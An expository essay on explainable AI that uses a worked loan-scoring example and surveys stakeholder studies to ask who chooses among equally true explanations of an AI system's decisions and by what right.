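# Who decides what counts as a good explanation of an AI system: stakeholders, domain experts and legitimacy

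## What has to be decided when an AI system is explained

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Interest is strongest where these systems help make decisions about individuals, such as whether a bank lends to someone, how a doctor treats a patient, or whether a judge grants bail. Most of these systems are built around a machine-learning model, a formula whose numerical settings a computer has fitted to past cases. A small model may have three settings, but a large one may have billions, too many for anyone to tell from them why one person got a high score and another a low one.

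A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses or oversees an AI system, or is affected by its outputs. Developers build the system. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank, that uses it to make or support decisions. The affected person is the one those decisions are about, such as a loan applicant or a patient. A domain expert, such as a doctor or a credit officer, is trained in the field where the deployer uses the system, and may know nothing about machine learning. A single decision usually has several true explanations that do not serve all these people equally well, so someone has to choose which to give.

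Developers can make a system understandable in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a trained person to follow directly, such as a short scorecard or a list of rules. Or they can keep a complex model and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find it ironic that the usual remedy for one complex technical system is to add another. Interpretable models need checking as well. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone must verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives each word a weight. Researchers had taken those weights for a direct view of the model's reasoning until later work cast doubt on it. Zhong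 (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing explanation methods, treats it as an empirical question whether the reader understands a model, even when every part of it is visible.

Explanations also differ in scope. A single-case (local) explanation covers one output, such as why a particular applicant got a particular score. A whole-model (global) explanation covers which factors raise or lower the model's scores in general.

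### One refusal, four true explanations

The need to choose arises even with a very simple model. Imagine a lender who scores loan applications by this rule:

score = 4 × income − 5 × late payments + 1 × years at address

The lender measures income in units of 10,000 euros and approves anyone who scores at least 12. One applicant earns 30,000 euros, has paid late twice and has lived at her address for a year. Her score is 12 − 10 + 1 = 3, so the lender refuses her.

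The rule is an interpretable model, and printing it would be a complete whole-model explanation. But the applicant wants to know what counted against her. A common way to answer is a feature attribution, which gives each input (or "feature") a share of the output, measured against a chosen reference case, the baseline. For an additive rule like this one, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. Two obvious baselines for the lender are the average of all applicants and the average of those it approved.

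| | Applicant | Average applicant | Share | Average approved applicant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (10,000 euros) | 3 | 4 | −4 | 4.5 | −6 |
| Late payments | 2 | 1.8 | −1 | 0.5 | −7.5 |
| Years at address | 1 | 4 | −3 | 5 | −4 |
| Score | 3 | 11 | −8 in all | 20.5 | −17.5 in all |

The main reason for the applicant's low score depends on whom the applicant is compared with, even though the applicant and the rule stay the same. If the comparison is with the average applicant, income is the main reason and late payments hardly matter. If it is with the average approved applicant, late payments are the main reason.

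The lender could also offer a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. She would have got the loan with an income of 52,500 euros, scoring 21 − 10 + 1 = 12, or with no late payments, scoring 12 − 0 + 1 = 13. These two counterfactuals and the two attributions are all true of the model. Other changes would also have been enough, such as an income of 40,000 euros with one late payment, or nine more years at the same address.

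An applicant who is refused a loan may look for a better job if she reads that her income was the problem, or set up a standing order if she reads about late payments. Before sending the letter, someone at the lender therefore has to decide which question the explanation should answer, which vocabulary, method and baseline to use, how much detail to include, and how to test whether the result is adequate.

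### Which question, and in whose words

People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) takes this as the main lesson of Miller's review of the social-science literature. A baseline expresses the alternative in numbers. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) give the example of grading software that awards a student a B+. They argue that the student's work should be compared with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everything the class handed in.

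By that standard, neither baseline in the loan example is quite right. The lender would also refuse the average applicant, who scores 11, so that comparison only shows why our applicant did worse than another applicant it would refuse. The average approved applicant scores 20.5, far above the 12 she needed, so that comparison shows why she did not pass comfortably rather than why she did not pass, which is what she asked.

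Someone has to decide what purpose an explanation should serve. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US law has long required lenders to state when they refuse credit. They see no natural way to choose between the two, because the goals differ. Counterfactuals serve recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision next time. Principal reasons work more like a justification, which gives reasons why a decision was right or permitted rather than describing how the system produced it. An applicant who learns only the shortest route to approval may never find out what else weighed heavily against her. She may instead want contestation, which means challenging the decision as wrong and seeking to have it reversed. If one of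 her two late payments is a clerical error, she needs to see late payments on the list of reasons, whatever their rank.

Martens and colleagues also stress the difference between asking why the system denied an applicant credit and asking why the applicant is not creditworthy. The applicant lost points for having moved recently. Whether a recent move makes anybody a worse borrower is a question about the world, and the rule may include years at address only because it correlates with repayment in the lender's records.

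The choice of vocabulary in an explanation affects what the reader can do. The lender can write "years at address", or "too short a time at your address", or merge the feature with others under a heading such as "stability". Barocas and colleagues add that features in a model do not map neatly onto actions in life. One action can change several features at once. Suppose the applicant follows the first counterfactual and moves to another town for a job that pays 52,500 euros. Her years at address fall to zero, she scores 21 − 10 + 0 = 11, and the lender refuses her again. The second counterfactual offers her recourse only if late payments drop out of the lender's count over time, because she cannot undo one.

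### Which method, which baseline, how much detail

The reversal in the table also occurs with other numbers. *Do not explain without context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar constructed example, in which a credit score equals 5/3 of wages plus 2/3 of savings. Wages were the most favourable factor when a customer was compared with all customers, and the most damaging when the same customer was compared with those who had repaid their loans. (The group averages in the paper's text produce this result only if one swaps the labels "savings" and "wages".) The paper also tests a ten-variable model on public credit data. For an applicant who had defaulted, monthly income was the most important factor in comparisons with the whole population and with those who repaid. In a comparison with other defaulters, the number of payments more than 90 days late and the use of revolving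 credit mattered more than income.

The effect is sometimes smaller. Merrick and Taly examined a model trained on data from the American lending platform Lending Club and a high-income borrower whom it would have turned down. Recently opened accounts were the main factor in the rejection whether the borrower was compared with all applicants or only with accepted ones. Credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income had shares of zero in the comparison with all applicants but small shares in the comparison with accepted ones. These are single cases, picked because they are instructive, and they do not show how often a lender's choice of baseline changes the top reason in practice.

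An attribution's dependence on its baseline is not a malfunction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that no attribution method is free of assumptions. When two methods disagree, they argue, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because each correctly answers a different question. That leaves the person choosing without much guidance, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) acknowledges that the criteria for choosing a baseline can be unclear. The law does not always supply them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows comparison either with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the pass mark.

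Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for using the pass mark as the point of comparison. A refusal notice is meant to explain why the lender refused rather than approved, and US lawmakers wanted it to teach applicants where they fell short, so the comparison should be with someone who only just qualified. This is a good argument, but it only narrows the choice, because different people can only just qualify. In the loan example, a person with an income of 40,000 euros, one late payment and one year at the address scores exactly 12, as does a person with 50,000 euros, two late payments and two years. Compared with the first person, the applicant's main problem is late payments (−5, with −4 for income), but compared with the second, it is income (−8, with 0 for late payments).

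In many models, the effect of one factor depends on the value of another, so an explanation depends on the method used to divide up joint effects as well as on the baseline. The most popular method, the Shapley value from game theory, switches the factors from the baseline to the applicant's values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages over every possible order. Shanklin and colleagues describe a case where this has an awkward result. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise a risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason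 listed. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would change the score fails in the opposite case, where either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing one then changes nothing, so both drop off the list. Other methods divide joint effects differently, and their results often conflict.

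The lender also has to decide whether to name one factor or all three, and whether to give amounts. More detail is not clearly better. Martens and colleagues contrast a list of the hundred most important features with the single remark that 200 dollars more income would have been enough. But the lender chooses what a short explanation leaves out. In one example from Martens and colleagues, a lender gives a refused woman a counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size, and withholds an equally true one, that the system would have approved her if she had been a man. A counterfactual with an exact figure can also give away a business secret by revealing the lender's cutoff.

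### Tests of a good explanation

An explanation is adequate if it meets the standard someone has set for it. Much of the research on such standards starts from the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, usually in the form Jacovi and Goldberg gave it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, and plausible if its reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In the loan example, a letter giving "employment stability" as the reason for refusal would be plausible to many applicants but unfaithful, because the rule contains no such factor. A letter giving a recent change of address as the reason would be faithful, though some readers would think it absurd.

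Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also explain why measuring how well people perform with an explanation does not show whether it is faithful. A system could, for instance, highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility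 an ethical issue. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the distinction and their view that faithfulness comes in degrees, and adds that a check of an explanation is useful only if the explanation could fail it.

The letter about employment stability is ruled out because it is not faithful. All four statements about the refused applicant are faithful, so faithfulness is not a basis for choosing among them.

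There is also no single agreed test of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues compare several, including two from research on language processing. To measure comprehensiveness, a tester removes the factors that an explanation names and checks how much the model's score changes. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps only those factors and checks whether the score stays about the same. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because "be faithful" is an incomplete instruction that doesn't specify what exactly the explanation claims, which comparisons the claim should be checked against, or how strictly it must hold.

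The loan rule is too simple for the two rankings to differ, but applying the same checks to the decision instead of the score reveals a related difficulty. Suppose the letter names only late payments, which account for the largest share of the gap between her score and the average approved applicant's. Replacing her two late payments with that group's average of 0.5 brings her score to 10.5, which is still a refusal. Keeping her late payments and setting everything else to the group's averages gives 13, an approval. Late payments alone are therefore not enough to cause the refusal, and bringing them to the average is not enough to reverse it. The same is true of income alone, with scores of 9 and 14.5. A letter that names both late payments and income passes both checks, since she scores 16.5 when both are replaced and 7 when only those two are kept. An auditor who checks the decision will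 therefore want both reasons, even if a lender that looks only for the largest share is content with one.

Some researchers would judge explanations by more than their fit to the model. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) studied how people judge explanations from a detector of fake product reviews, and found that they wanted to know both why the classifier had decided as it did and why the review was fake. The paper therefore proposes testing whether an explanation fits the model and whether it fits the world, and it treats adequacy as a relation between an explanation and its reader. On that view, the lender must know something about the applicant, as well as the letter and the model, to establish that its letter is adequate.

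### The right to choose

The available tests leave several possible explanations, so someone has to use judgment to choose among them. In practice, that is usually whoever writes the letter to the applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a considerable power. At best the lender uses it to guess what is good for the applicant, and at worst to serve its own interests.

Whether the lender is entitled to that power is a question of legitimacy, which means having the right to decide for others. Perceived legitimacy means only that people accept the decision. A decision can have either one without the other. A lender might try out all four statements on refused applicants, find that the one about late payments draws the fewest complaints, and adopt it. This would measure perceived legitimacy without showing whether the lender had any right to make that choice for them. A rule that a legislature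 adopted after a fair hearing of everyone concerned may be legitimate and still produce letters that people dislike. The two are easy to confuse because acceptance is one of the reasons organisations explain AI systems. Martens and colleagues list it among five such purposes, and they warn that current explanations may create an illusion of accountability while the true reasons for decisions escape scrutiny.

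Some people hold that an explanation is owed whatever its effect. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites the phrase "right to explanation" in debates on European data-protection law as a sign that many people think it is wrong in itself to make a decision about someone without giving reasons. The paper adds that it is hard to say how to evaluate an explanation given only because it is owed.

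### How the field came to ask "to whom?"

The need for explanation is about as old as practical AI. In the 1970s and early 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning with hand-written rules. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, already had a component for explaining itself. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), explanation soon proved necessary for two separate reasons, because developers had to test the system and users had to be able to trust it. The programs could print a trace of every rule they had applied, but developers found these traces hard to interpret. Users found them largely unintelligible, because human experts did not recognise the reasoning in them. The boom in expert systems was over by the time researchers had worked out how to rebuild the rules in terms that experts would recognise.

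Deep learning brought the problem back in the 2010s in a harder form, since a neural network has no rules to print. The name XAI is generally traced to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Much of the new work focused on inventing techniques, and it often called systems "interpretable" without saying to whom. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable rather than whether it is, an idea they credit to earlier work by Kirsch. They sorted the people around a system into six roles. In one of their scenarios, a loan applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender worries that an applicant who understands the system too well will game it.

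The question is still open. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) starts from the same difficulty in medicine, where the same prediction has to be explained to clinicians who want to inspect what each factor contributed and to patients who need an account they can follow without being alarmed.

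## Who the stakeholders are and what they ask for

A lender that wants its refusal letters to suit their recipients has to decide who those recipients are, find out or guess what they want, and choose a method, baseline and wording accordingly. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this. Most early proposals drew on the literature or professional experience, and few of the researchers had asked the stakeholders.

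### Dividing people into groups

The six roles that Tomsett and colleagues described in 2018 are based on a person's relationship to a system. In the same year, Preece and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, grouped people by motive into four communities. Developers want explanations for testing and debugging. Theorists, mostly researchers, want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, who in this paper include lawyers, journalists, politicians and computer scientists, want assurance that a system is fair and that someone is accountable for it. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output or justifying what they did. One person can belong to several communities, such as a criminologist who builds a prediction tool for her own research and worries about its effects on society.

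Preece and colleagues then used these motives to infer which explanation methods each community would prefer. Developers and theorists mostly check whether a system is built correctly, so they want explanations drawn from the model's inner workings. Users and ethicists mostly check whether it is the right system for its purpose, and post-hoc explanations often serve them well. Preece and colleagues admit that this risks overgeneralising. A more serious problem is that the "users" category includes people whose interests can conflict. In their example of an insurer that prices policies with AI, the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the client are all users, although the client may want to dispute a price that the director wants to defend. They also observe that developers, theorists and ethicists write nearly all the research on explanation, and users hardly any.

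In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) distinguish developers, deployers, regulators, affected parties and users, and by users they mean people such as doctors and loan officers who work with a system's recommendations. From more than 100 publications they extracted 29 "desiderata", things that stakeholders supposedly want from AI systems, such as trust, usability and legal compliance. In their account, an explanation method is meant to produce information that helps a person understand the system, and that understanding is meant to help satisfy a desideratum. Separating these steps helps to locate the fault when an explanation fails. The method may have produced the wrong information, the reader may not have understood it, or she may have understood it and still not have what she wanted.

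A reader can understand an explanation fully and still be dissatisfied, because people usually want a system to have some quality, such as fairness, and also want to be able to tell whether it does. An explanation directly helps only with the second. A loan applicant who learns that the lender considers how long people have lived at their address may conclude that the rule is unfair to those who have to move often, but the explanation doesn't change the rule.

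The evidence behind the list is thin. More than 60 of the publications claimed, without testing it, that explanation helps people trust AI systems to the right degree. Of the eleven that did test it, two found support, three had mixed results and six found nothing conclusive. Where a publication did not say who wanted something, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a group themselves, mostly by common sense. They listed fairness, ethical conduct, informed consent and security as what affected parties want. The list has no entry for recourse or contestation, the two things a refused loan applicant is most likely to need an explanation for. They present the list as open to extension, but a developer who used it to plan a refusal letter would find little reason to help the applicant with either.

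McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, list eight groups of stakeholders, among them courts, insurers and accident investigators, and six purposes for explanations, including challenging a decision. For each purpose, they describe what kind of explanation is needed and when. A doctor deciding whether to act on a prediction needs an explanation of that prediction at that moment. A regulator approving a system can use an explanation of the whole model before anyone relies on the system. Someone who challenges a decision needs an explanation of that decision afterwards. They drew these purposes from their own work with developers, industry and regulators, and called for empirical studies to check them. They also warn that no explanation method provides a justification. A method can show that a factor weighs heavily, but the people who built the model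 have to give the reasons for letting it do so.

Suresh and colleagues (2021) describe stakeholders by their knowledge and objectives rather than by their roles. As *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues) summarises their objection, role-based schemes do not separate what a person knows from what she is trying to do, and people in any role may want to check a model for bias. The objectives range from long-term goals, such as understanding a model, through immediate aims, such as debugging it or contesting its decision, to specific tasks. On this view, a loan officer and an applicant who both suspect an error have the same aim but different knowledge, because the officer knows how lending works and the applicant knows that a recorded late payment never happened.

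The refused applicant from the loan example has a different place in each scheme:

| | Groups | Her place | What she presumably wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preece and colleagues | Four communities | A user, like the lender's staff and directors | Help in deciding what to do |
| Langer and colleagues | Five classes | An affected party | A fair and ethical system, informed consent |
| McDermid and colleagues | Eight classes | A "prediction-recipient" | A single-case explanation after the decision, if she challenges it |
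| Suresh and colleagues | None | Someone who knows her own records but not the model | Whatever serves her present aim |

### People with several roles

In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) said that much of the earlier work matching groups to needs was speculative, and they interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. All but two had experience in more than one role. Four described themselves as end-users although their main job was now something else, and some interviewees' comments drew on jobs they no longer held.

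Only about half of the interviewees said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones, although the interviewers had expected this of everyone. Three said outright that they wanted to know how the AI worked. Four said that they, or others in their position, did not need to go into the technical details, but eleven could think of circumstances in which they or others would need to. Interviewees often talked more readily about other people's needs than about their own. Many preferred to question an engineer or to try the system on unusual cases. They were also more curious about the data than about the algorithm.

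People's needs did not closely match their job titles either. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that lawyers and contract managers may need similar explanations, and that end-users and policy analysts may both need to see the unusual cases in which a system starts to fail. This supports the objection to grouping stakeholders by role, although 18 interviews cannot show how common such overlaps are.

The 18 interviewees all had postgraduate degrees, 16 were men, and the researchers found them through professional contacts, so their answers don't show that half of all stakeholders can do without explanations. Several could walk over to a developer's desk and ask, but a loan applicant cannot, and the letter may be her only source of information.

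### Experts and lay people rate the same criteria

If aims matter more than roles, the same person should want different things from an explanation on different occasions. Liao and colleagues tested this with 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Participants rated the importance of twelve criteria for a good explanation, drawn from the literature, on a scale from 1 to 5. They did this for purposes such as auditing a model, making a decision with its help or getting a first idea of what it can do. Each expert considered one of five applications, including loan approval and medical diagnosis. The crowd workers, selected because they owned financial assets, all considered an investment assistant.

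The experts' ratings changed with the purpose, but the type of application made no detectable difference. In the combined results, faithfulness was clearly rated highest for auditing, averaging 4.66. For getting a first idea of a system, it averaged 4.10, slightly below ease of understanding at 4.24. One expert explained that leaving out some details may help people new to a system.

Experts and crowd workers both rated faithfulness, openness about the explanation's own limits, and an indication of how certain the AI is as the three most important criteria overall. Crowd workers rated tailoring an explanation to its reader higher than experts did (3.88 vs. 3.14) and brevity lower (2.98 vs. 3.45). Both differences remain after excluding model improvement, a purpose that only the experts rated. An expert who shortens an explanation for lay readers may therefore be following a preference that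 those readers do not share.

The samples were small, and people rated imagined situations, so they might behave differently in real ones. A crowd worker who values faithfulness also cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful. Respondents could rate only the criteria on the list, which Liao and colleagues had compiled from research papers. Liao and colleagues themselves describe the field's choice of criteria as a value judgement.

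### What affected people ask when they put the questions

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let people ask their own questions. Their 24 participants had little or no experience with AI. Half of them, mainly job-seekers and the counsellors who advise them, considered a system that the Austrian employment service had planned to use to score job-seekers' chances of finding work. The other half, mostly retired people but also care workers and a doctor, considered a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm when they fall. The participants had to vote on whether to adopt the system, as if in a small referendum. Before voting, they could question a researcher for 15 minutes, and then for another 15 minutes with the help of a list of sample questions that came from AI developers and designers.

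They asked 388 questions in all:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Technical features, such as inputs, limits and errors | 187 |
| Use in practice | 89 |
| Background, such as purpose and responsibility | 69 |
| Data | 43 |

The totals make the participants look mainly interested in technology, partly because of the list the researcher handed out. Participants asked many of the technical questions, and most of those about data, only after receiving it, and they read some of them out word for word. Before that, nobody asked how reliable the predictions were, but people did ask which personal details the employment system took into account, what mistakes it might make, how people would use it and why anyone wanted it. Participants found that the list raised points they had not considered, but they would have seemed to want different things if the study had ended after the first 15 minutes.

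Eighteen questions were about why the system was introduced, and most of these concerned the employment service. One job-seeker asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" Schmude and colleagues found that people who thought a system risky tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who thought it harmless tended to ask how it worked. None of the four explanations in the loan example would answer a question about intentions. Even a faithful attribution may not explain why the lender uses a scoring rule or what it hopes to gain.

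A plain answer could change someone's opinion of a system. One counsellor asked what the input "regional labour market" meant. The researcher said it described how many jobs were available in an area but also stood in for where a person lived. The counsellor called this quite discriminatory. After getting more information, nine people became more confident about their vote, but six felt they understood the system less well than they had thought. One job-seeker just wanted to know how the researcher would vote.

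The task probably influenced the questions, because these people were judging a proposal and none had just received a low score. Only six questions asked how the system would handle a particular case, which is probably the first thing a refused applicant wants to know.

### What people want and what they find

The largest comparison of stakeholder groups so far concerns generative AI, systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. They asked about 13 features related to transparency, which is broader than explanation. Six are things a user might see while using a system, such as a plain-language explanation, cited sources or an indication of confidence. The other seven, such as independent audits, privacy policies and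 a way to complain, concern oversight.

Respondents rated the importance of each feature and said whether the tool they had used last, or one they used regularly, offered it. The researchers converted the ratings to a 0-to-100 scale and subtracted the percentage of respondents who said their tool offered the feature to get what they call a gap.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
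| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance of the features (0 to 100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who find a feature available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Average gap | 35–36 | 17–19 | 22–23 |
| Gap for indications of confidence | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Know of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

(The paper's text and its chart give slightly different average gaps, hence the ranges. System cards are documents in which developers describe a system's workings, tests and known limits.)

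End-users, builders and policymakers all put accuracy and privacy first when asked what mattered most when they used AI. Their other priorities were similar but differed in emphasis. End-users cared more than the others about cited sources, builders cared more than end-users about understanding how a system works, and policymakers gave more weight to audits and information about training data. A third of policymakers prioritized knowing when something is AI-generated, compared with 13 to 15% of the other two groups. Smith and colleagues point out that recent transparency laws in the EU and California deal mainly with that kind of disclosure.

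What people wanted also changed with the situation, as Suresh and colleagues would have predicted. When a chatbot answered a question about the magnetic north pole, 12% of end-users chose a statement of what the system should not be used for as one of the three most useful features. When the question was about a headache that had lasted for hours, 44% did. The share of builders who picked at least one oversight feature rose from 56% to 77% when they had to choose a model for a product.

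### Do the gaps show power?

Smith and colleagues call the gap in availability "a power signal". The groups rate importance almost alike, so their gaps between importance and availability differ almost entirely because of what they find available. Builders have the most influence over which features exist and in what form, and they also find the most features available. The paper cites Suresh and colleagues, who argue that the people who design explanation tools tend to have technical training and already hold power, so the tools will keep serving them unless others take part.

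The figures are compatible with this view, but they could have other causes. The survey measured whether people thought a feature was available, and nobody checked whether it was. A builder and an end-user may have had different tools in mind, or noticed different things in the same tool. 80% of builders and 66% of end-users said privacy information was available, and Smith and colleagues think builders probably know better where to look and how to read what they find. Many respondents could not answer. For independent audits, 121 of the 400 did not know, and the calculation leaves them out. Counting them as people who lack the feature would change the gaps by an amount that depends on which groups they came from.

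Another problem is that none of the groups was a random sample. The researchers recruited policymakers mostly through acquaintances and acquaintances of acquaintances. The paper is inconsistent about where most of the builders came from. According to the main text it was Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, but according to the appendix it was the researchers' professional networks. Someone who knows a researcher on AI transparency is more likely than a typical colleague to have heard of system cards, so the 53% and 49% may be too high for builders and policymakers in general.

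It is also doubtful that the builders in the survey have this power. The group includes product teams that build on other companies' models, and these teams depend on whatever documentation the supplier publishes. They too had a 29-point gap for indications of confidence, which would be odd if builders' wishes decided what gets built. Smith and colleagues accept that power does not explain why some features are missing for all three groups.

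The strongest reply is that familiarity and power are connected. If companies publish information in a form that only trained people can find and read, they favour those people, whether they mean to or not. That may well be true, but a survey of users' impressions contains no evidence about how companies decide what to publish. The researchers recorded how much each respondent knew about coding and AI. If end-users with technical skills had gaps as small as the builders', familiarity would be the better explanation. Comparing all three groups on one tool, with a checked list of its features, would show which features are missing and which ones people have overlooked.

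### Whose wants count

Studies like these can correct a designer's guesses, such as that lay readers mainly want short explanations or that affected people never ask who is responsible. But their results depend on whom the researchers counted as a stakeholder. The end-users in the survey by Smith and colleagues use generative AI themselves, the crowd workers played the part of investors, and Hoffman and colleagues spoke only to professionals. Of these four studies, only the one by Schmude and colleagues, which was one of the smallest, set out to include people about whom someone else would make decisions with the system's help. None set out to recruit people because a developer had used their records to train a model, although Tomsett and colleagues' scheme gives such people a separate role.

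Even a simple summary of what stakeholders want requires deciding how much weight to give each group. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, about 37% of respondents say that current practice reflects their needs very well, but the figure rises to 43% if each group is weighted equally. The survey included 250 end-users and 56 policymakers because end-users were easier to recruit, which doesn't justify giving their wishes more or less weight.

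Langer and colleagues say that wants need a moral or legal justification as well as evidence that people have them, so a want is not a valid claim just because many people share it. Few end-users made disclosure a priority, but that does not show that the laws are mistaken, since a label on an AI-generated picture also protects people who never use the tools. In one of Langer and colleagues' examples, someone with a low score on a recruitment test asks for an explanation, but giving it might teach future candidates how to cheat and make the test worthless. A survey could establish how many candidates want the explanation and how many employers object, but whether the candidate should get it depends on what the employer owes to people it rejects.

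## How developers settle the question by default

Few organisations work out whose wants should count before they start explaining their systems. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that the organisations lacked a framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, still found no guidance in the literature to help data scientists choose a method that suits a given need. Researchers had listed what stakeholders want and what each method can do, but in different vocabularies and with no way to match the two. Developers therefore tend to decide whose wants count as a by-product of a series of technical decisions.

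### From the model to the page

The choice of model already affects the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained two kinds of model on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the feature attributions differed even for a patient on whom the models agreed. With data on German borrowers, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a typical person under one model also worked under another. So when a team picks the faster of two equally accurate models, it also changes the reasons people will get.

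Next the team picks an explanation method. Two popular ones are LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, which calculates Shapley values. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had explained a model. About 71% had used feature attribution, in 16 versions. Their main reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to implement or well documented (53%) and that it was popular (47%). Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

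SHAP also needs a baseline, a set of cases for comparison, and the choice of cases can change the main reason SHAP gives for a decision. A developer who reuses the training data as the baseline has made this choice, perhaps without noticing. The amount of computation can matter too, because SHAP usually estimates its values from random samples, and Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same case can list different features as important.

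Someone also has to shorten the list of features. Data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) typically look at the top five to ten. That is a sensible number for finding faults in a model, but a letter usually has room for fewer.

The last step is to turn the output into words and pictures. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 194 graduate students, most with some data science experience. The students had to explain a device that checks eye photographs for damage caused by diabetes, and the researchers analysed the explanations meant for nurses and patients. In the first of two experiments, 98% of the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the photograph, usually with a ready-made tool. Almost half didn't say what the highlighting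 meant. One student printed the numerical attributions for the top row of pixels. The researchers judged that 88% of the explanations would make sense only to someone who knew machine learning.

The students had instructions to write in plain language, but only four explanations of individual results were readable enough for a 13- or 14-year-old. In the second experiment, where following the instructions counted towards their grades, the students met more of the requirements, but their explanations were hardly easier to understand.

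From one of the better handouts, the patient learned what the scan had found, how serious it was and that she should see an eye specialist urgently. None of this explains how the model works. Clinical professionals who spoke to the researchers wanted even the best handouts shortened to little more than the result, the personal data used, the next step and someone to contact. A developer who starts from an explanation tool is unlikely to write such a handout, because the tool answers a question the patient may not be asking.

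The students had no nurses, patients or designers to consult, and the researchers judged the results themselves, so a product team with more help might do better. But not every team checks its explanations. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 12% had run a user study, 24% had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful or assumed that they were, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) also named checking quality as one of their main difficulties.

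### Explanations for engineers

In 2017, Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg complained that researchers in explainable AI were designing explanations for themselves rather than for the people who were supposed to use them. They called this "inmates running the asylum", after a book by Alan Cooper about programmers who design software without regard for its users. Martens and colleagues repeated the complaint in 2025, and there is some support for it in what researchers publish. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, most of them from 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and 11% included a study with users. (User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they left out of this count.)

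Bhatt and colleagues found the same bias in practice. Most of the single-case explanations that organisations had deployed went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to find faults in their own models. In a table of eight selected examples, five served engineers and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, so none served the person the decision was about. Even a system that produced counterfactuals about access to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, served engineers rather than people seeking recourse.

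The organisations had practical reasons for this. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could have revealed private data. Explanations also often conflicted with what domain experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a correlation with no causal basis. A company understandably does not want to send a customer such an explanation, but if the explanation is faithful, withholding it also hides the model's reliance on something odd.

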